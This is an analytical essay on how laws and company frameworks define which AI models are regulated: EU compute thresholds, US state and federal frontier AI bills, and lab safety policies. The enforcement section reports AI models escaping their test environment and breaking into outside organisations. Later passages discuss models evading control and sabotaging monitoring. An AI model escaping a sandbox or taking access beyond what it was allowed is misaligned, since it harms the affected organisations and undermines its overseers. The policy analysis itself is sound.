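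In December 2023, opponents of such software asked the Conseil d'État for an urgent order against a group of communes. The judge refused because the case was not urgent enough, partly because the face recognition function had not been activated there, and did not decide whether the software was lawful. A dormant function is therefore hard to challenge until someone uses it, and the people being filmed are unlikely to know when that happens.

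A law could prohibit public bodies from having any software that *can* recognise faces. This test of latent capability would have covered BriefCam whether or not its face recognition was on. It would also have covered a police force that bought the program just to search hours of footage for a car, and a city employee's phone that unlocks by face. One known use of the function is modest evidence for such a broad rule, although there may have been others that the CNIL never heard about. A narrower rule could require suppliers to remove the function before delivery, or to make the software record each time somebody switches the function on.

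### Asking another police force

By May 2024, 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police face recognition, according to a trade association cited by MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post. These laws generally bind bodies that the legislature controls. San Francisco's 2019 ban, for example, covers the police and other city departments but not businesses or federal agencies, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported at the time.

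San Francisco's police have acknowledged at least five searches by outside agencies since the ban. In 2020 and 2021 two officers sent pictures of suspects in robberies, assaults and stabbings to a regional intelligence centre, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the city's ordinance and the department had not authorised them. The city did not penalise the department.

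Officers in Austin, Texas, did this more often and with more success. After the city's 2020 ban, they received results from at least 13 face searches, all run by the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI. Some searches appeared to produce hits. At least two of the men identified were later awaiting trial, and one of them said he was innocent. Austin officers had explicitly requested the search by email in at least six cases, but it was unclear whether they had asked at all in at least seven others.

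Those seven cases matter for how legislators word a ban. A ban on running searches would have covered none of the 13 cases, and a ban on requesting them might have missed more than half. Austin's council anticipated this and also prohibited its employees from using "information obtained" from face recognition, except in cases of imminent danger approved by the city manager. Officers received the results even though the rule was already broad enough to cover them.

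Such a broad rule also creates problems. Mike Sena, director of the San Francisco region's intelligence centre, said that if his analysts identified a possible murderer they would not "just sit on it". Under a rule like Austin's, the police receiving that lead would have to ignore it unless an exception applied. The same would apply to a tip from a shop that uses face recognition on its customers, which The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) described as another way for such results to reach the police. Officers may also not know that a lead came from face recognition, since investigators rarely mention it in their reports.

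When Pittsburgh's council passed its face recognition ban in 2020, one member, Ricky Burgess, called it "window dressing" because the city's police worked so closely with state agencies that had the technology. The police department says it does not use face recognition. Virginia and New Orleans have since reversed their bans, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025).

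A statewide law would bind both Austin and Leander, but someone would still need to check whether officers follow it. San Francisco's five searches became public because the city requires its police to report each year on how they use surveillance technology. Austin's became public through records requests and anonymous sources, nearly four years after the ban.

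## The EU test of "high-impact capabilities" and its compute presumption

General-purpose AI models, unlike face software, do too many things for a precise list of their abilities to be feasible, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Act still defines its top class of these models by capability. Its best-known number, 10^25 operations of training compute, is only evidence that a model belongs in that class.

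### A class defined by comparison

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

This test depends on how a model ranks against others. The Act doesn't specify any task a model must be able to do, such as breaking into a network, or whether the most advanced models are the top three or the top thirty. The European Commission expects the threshold to rise as models improve, so a model could fall below it without changing, because other models had overtaken it.

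A threshold that rises with the state of the art makes sense for unknown dangers, which will probably appear first in the strongest models. It works less well for known ones. A model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when somebody releases a better model. The European Commission accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

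### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Article 51 requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, for judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is meant to specify these in delegated acts, secondary laws that it can adopt itself. It had not done so when it wrote its guidelines in July 2025, so in practice the main test was Article 51(2)'s presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

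The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and a notification can therefore arrive before the model exists.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can offer actual or forecast benchmark results. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the provider must notify again when the relevant facts change substantially.

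Safeguards don't help a provider make this argument, because the Commission will count refusal training and filters only towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. The test is one of latent capability, and the Commission applies it more consistently than the Ninth Circuit did in *Zellmer*, where Meta won because of how Facebook had set up its system. The test also differs from the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate intimate images, which the provider of a general image model can avoid by adding adequate safeguards. The stricter approach is reasonable here because safeguards can fail and the provider's duties include checking whether they work.

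The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
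- its reach among businesses and its number of registered users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model of middling ability could therefore enter the top class because it is popular, so this criterion is closer to a trigger based on use than to one based on capability. A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

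### What membership brings

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission uses a compute figure for this wider class too. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text. But a model's abilities can override the compute figure. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the class even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model is included even if its training took fewer than 10^23.

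Article 55 places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-source providers of these models also lose their exemption from some of the general duties. The Commission expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the large training run.

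Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document. The code concentrates on four risk areas, which the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think tank's commentary from August 2026, lists as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over the model
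- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

The code therefore lists the specific dangers that Article 3(64) leaves out. A model enters the class because it ranks near the top, and its provider then has to examine what the model could do in each of these areas. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

### Estimating a model's compute

For a large language model of the usual dense kind, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the Commission accepts this approximation:

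training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

One of the Commission's example models has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, which is 27 times below the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would use 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and the Act would presume that it is among the most advanced. With that much text, a model reaches the threshold at about 46 billion parameters.

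A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example of this method uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes the chips run at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

Deciding which operations to include is harder. The Commission generally wants providers to count every operation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

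| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning by the provider | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training older models whose parameters the provider reuses or merges | Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the provider distils into this one |
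| | Failed experiments that taught only the staff something |

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is generous near the 10^25 threshold, since a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within it.

### When somebody else changes the model

Further training by the original provider normally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company can't escape its duties by splitting one model's development into stages. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) infers that smaller variants of a large general-purpose model are also general-purpose models.

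Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that would be about 5 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations instead. If the original model has systemic risk, the Act's presumption also applies to the new one.

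The Commission says that few modifications may yet meet the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that modifying a bigger model takes proportionally more compute, so a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. Although the threshold is a fair measure of added training, it is a poor measure of added danger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. A company doing this would not normally be trying to teach the model much. The threshold is only indicative, however, so the Commission could still treat a small modification as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk.

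### The case for counting operations

The best argument for using compute is that a company can calculate it from its training plan, before the model is released. *Recital 111*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. A regulator who waited for that knowledge would have no say over how the company tested the model before release. User numbers would also come too late, because they are available only after release.

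Checking a model's training compute also costs little. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from autumn 2024, argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be ruinous for startups and require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk. A compute threshold instead assigns the testing to companies that can afford it, because models above the threshold are expensive to train.

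Finally, compute is less open to dispute than a benchmark score, which can change with the wording of the prompts or the tools the tester provides. Two engineers with the same training records should reach similar compute totals. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure and a lot of power. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chip use, and in cooperative conditions software has distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95 percent accuracy.

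Regulators still rely on the figures that developers report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have not set up an independent technical way to verify them. Transformer argued that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it when it has a good chance of being caught. That is plausible for outright lies, but less so for favourable assumptions about what to count.

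### The case against

The relation between compute and capability changes over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Models with identical capabilities can therefore fall on different sides of the compute threshold depending on when they were trained. Distillation weakens the relation further. A small model learns from the outputs of a large one and acquires much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Since the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model, the small model's official total can greatly understate the compute behind its abilities.

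Models that reason at length before answering raise a different problem, because much of their compute goes into each reply rather than into training. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The numbers are illustrative, but they would put the first model well above the EU's threshold and the second well below it. Under the Commission's rules, compute used to train a model to reason counts towards the total, but compute the finished model uses to reason for a customer does not. A developer could use several such techniques to stay under the threshold.

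Ansari argues that developments like these make it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. The AI Act can work without this being true, as long as compute is a reasonable first guess that the European Commission or the provider can then correct. Ansari also accepts thresholds as a useful way to pick out models for closer attention. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

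Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, though. The harmless model's provider has the test results and good reason to submit them. To correct a miss, the Commission has to notice the dangerous model, gather evidence and designate it, perhaps against the provider's wishes. Designation also requires judging capability directly, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when it gained its enforcement powers.

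### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Several American laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The Center for Data Innovation cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, on how many models cross it. The first was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's presumption will cover more models than that, because it also includes those between 10^25 and 10^26.

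It would be strange to call 200 models the most advanced. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown sixteenfold between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and August 2026. To keep pace, the threshold would have had to rise from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

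Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

If the aim is to cover only the leading models, the growth of training runs is a reason to raise the compute threshold, and the definition in Article 3(64) supports doing so. A legislator more worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, would want a lower threshold or a different test, because better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less and less compute.

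Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Without the list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether any provider has successfully contested its classification, or whether the Commission has designated a model below the compute threshold.

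### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still describes informal discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice".

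The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The classification therefore already affects what companies have to explain to the regulator. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on other companies' models.

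In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman told the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

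In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

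Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run, and so does the duty to assess its risks. If the exclusion prevails, the duties in Article 55 might not apply to an unreleased model, even if it exceeded every rival in capability and compute. The EU Court of Justice may have to decide.

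On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be the first under the rules for general-purpose models. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays that the proceedings could open in December, though the decision might slip into January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

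## US frontier AI statutes and bills: lines drawn by compute and revenue

European law uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. American legislators also rely on compute, but they have mostly dropped the capability test. California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can't avoid that classification by showing that its model is weak, and no agency can extend it to a capable model trained with less compute. A revenue threshold then determines which developers have the heavier duties.

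### The case against a capability trigger

The 10^26 figure was already in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, points out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

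A law could instead refer to dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think that would be a mistake for now. They don't favour compute thresholds either, but their reasons for not writing abilities into law are a good defence of the legislators' reluctance to do so. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties are likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to tell what the model can do. Regulation at this stage is also meant largely to gather evidence of danger, by making companies test their models and disclose the results, and a law that applied only after somebody had demonstrated the danger would come too late to help with that.

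Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if a company owed duties only after finding a dangerous ability, it would have a good reason not to look for one. This is less of a problem with face recognition, because vendors want customers to know that their products can identify people, whereas AI developers don't market chatbots as good at designing pathogens.

### California, New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, confirms that three states have enacted frontier AI laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The three laws now use nearly the same definitions, which sort developers into three groups.

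A developer has no obligations if all its models stay below 10^26 operations. Once a model exceeds that threshold, the developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

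The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
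| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million, for repeat violations | $3 million, for repeat violations |

These duties are light. SB 315, the strictest of the three, passed the Illinois House unanimously with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took this support as a sign that the leading companies did not expect the bill to burden them much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), observes that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that covers every required heading but contains little substance. Bullock's example is xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in general terms. The Illinois audits could in principle help, but the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to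 compete by being undemanding.

Even if two states' laws use identical wording, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that states may count compute differently, for instance when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

### What New York removed

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its main duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amendments of March 2026 replaced these thresholds with California's compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

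The main reason was probably uniformity. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, with the amendments already agreed, she said it built on California's law to create a common benchmark. Two definitions of a frontier model would have required developers to do two sets of calculations, and California's definition was already in force.

Removing the cost floor probably matters little at first. On the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $112 million, so a model that met either the compute or the cost condition would usually have met both. But at $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $56 million, and the law would not have covered the model even though it was just as capable. The revenue line protects small companies more directly, and it does not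 exempt a rich company because its chips got cheaper.

The distillation clause is a bigger loss. It was the only part of the three laws aimed at small models that get their abilities from large ones. As an example of a strong small model, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The clause would have been awkward to enforce, since a regulator would have had to trace which models' outputs a company had trained on. But without it, even the richest developer has no obligations for a distilled model below the compute threshold.

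### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the override was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

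The frontier provisions became a separate bill in July, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 line and adds two tiers by company size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
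| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; register; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier assess continually whether its precautions are adequate |

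The June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties. The July bill drops that exemption, so a startup that trains a model above 10^26 operations has to report on it. But the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however strong its models were. If the size tiers are meant to identify the companies doing the most advanced work, spending alone would be a better test.

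The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending lines by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set each line where it best separates developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithms. But such advances are a reason to lower the compute line. LawAI had warned California's policy advisers that a threshold may turn out to cover too little as well as too much. An Under Secretary who concluded that 10^26 was too high would have to ask Congress to change it. The EU's AI Act doesn't restrict the Commission in this way.

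The licensed verifiers are the bill's most ambitious part. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover models that the developer used only internally. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of revocation would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which the Illinois auditors mostly lack.

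Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it did, the three state laws would largely give way to it.

### The Senate draft

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, have been working on a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10, citing unnamed sources, that theirs was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and that they might introduce it as early as the following week. The senators had not released the text, so the public could not see which models or companies it would cover.

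According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election. Two months later, supporters of federal legislation were still asking Congress to act.

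### Capability inside the framework

Legislators did write down which abilities worry them. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
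- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The law applies this list through the framework, after other criteria have determined which developers it covers. A large developer must identify the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", assess each frontier model against them, and consider the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The state laws contain much the same requirement, and California's expressly allows several tiers of thresholds.

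So American law already requires capability thresholds, but lets each company set its own. This avoids part of the incentive problem, because the law covers large developers based on their compute and revenue, so they have to test their models whatever they expect to find. A developer can still choose easy tests, or set a threshold so high that none of its models will reach it soon. Under the state laws, a company that did so openly would mainly risk embarrassment.

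The federal verifiers would assess whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. Their standard would be loose, because the FRONTIER Act treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more capable model usually has larger expected benefits, so a developer could cite the same ability that makes its model dangerous as a reason to accept the risk. Bullock found it unclear whether the June draft would require a developer to act on a verifier's findings. The July bill may settle that, since it calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

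### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to regulate by their spending, without reference to their models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. American law therefore often regulates the bank as an institution, whereas regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same once it leaves the factory.

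Some of the risks they describe aren't tied to a single model, so a rule that assessed each model separately could miss them. A spy might steal the design of a powerful training algorithm. An employee might sabotage the systems that a company uses to monitor its AI. A company might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute line. It might also own a highly autonomous model that has no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one that does, and the danger would come from letting them work together.

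Regulating by company spending may also be more practical, because legislators can track which companies spend billions more easily than they can track training methods, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the methods do. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

The paper expressly leaves aside narrow systems, including face recognition. This makes sense because Clearview AI was a small company when it built its face search engine, and a spending threshold high enough to single out the frontier AI companies would not have covered it. Regulators could instead name the one well-understood function that made it dangerous. In general-purpose AI, by contrast, the most worrying abilities currently appear first in models that only a few companies can afford to train.

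The objection is that this may not last. As training methods improve, a small firm can build a model with abilities that required a very large company's budget two years earlier, or it can start from somebody else's model. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for both the original training and later fine-tuning, but leaves unclear whether a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model has "trained" one. A pure spending trigger would certainly exempt the startup. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor sparing small companies because it encourages experiment and saves regulators' time. I think that is right for duties meant to uncover unknown risks, since the largest developers will probably meet those risks first. The argument is weak if the startup's model can already help somebody make a virus. Combining a compute line for basic duties with a size line for expensive ones, as the states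 and the FRONTIER Act do, is a reasonable compromise.

### 10^25 or 10^26

The compute line became a political dispute in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. But Anthropic's draft set its compute line at 10^25, ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's.

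David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, attacked that number the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticized the threshold again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he compared the proposed line with the leading models, which use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many. Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

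The closest thing to an official reply is a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino was mostly answering safety advocates, who thought the bill too weak. He defended a "risk threshold" as taken directly from California law, but this appears to mean the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic. It can't mean the compute line, because the bill's differs from California's, which is 10^26. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft, and Cimino's clearest promise was to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

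Anthropic had responded to both parts of Sacks's complaint before the leak. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that a compute threshold carries risks. In August 2026, Amodei responded to the charge that Anthropic wanted rules to shut out competitors, writing that the company tried "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (reported in Fortune, 2026). A threshold that covers much smaller developers fits that aim only if the expensive duties apply just to the large ones.

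Sacks is right that a compute line at 10^25 would reach startups. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $11 million, which many startups can raise. But his objection is mainly about cost, which a bill can address with a revenue or spending line while keeping the compute line low. The comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive, because it shows that a model at 10^25 is far from the most advanced but not that it is harmless.

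## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds voluntarily before any state required them to. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU's AI Act.

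In these frameworks, the trigger is what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and the compute thresholds that come with them.

### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and was still current in early December. It has four thresholds.

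| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for reporting weaknesses, security against theft |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
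| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Logging and analysis of all critical development work, research on security, outside review |

A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The third threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends on use as well as ability. A model might not meet it while kept in a laboratory but would if it ran much of a company's software. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking.

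OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, with two levels in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat unaided |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
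| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. The framework is meant to prevent harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at about 50 people or $1 billion.

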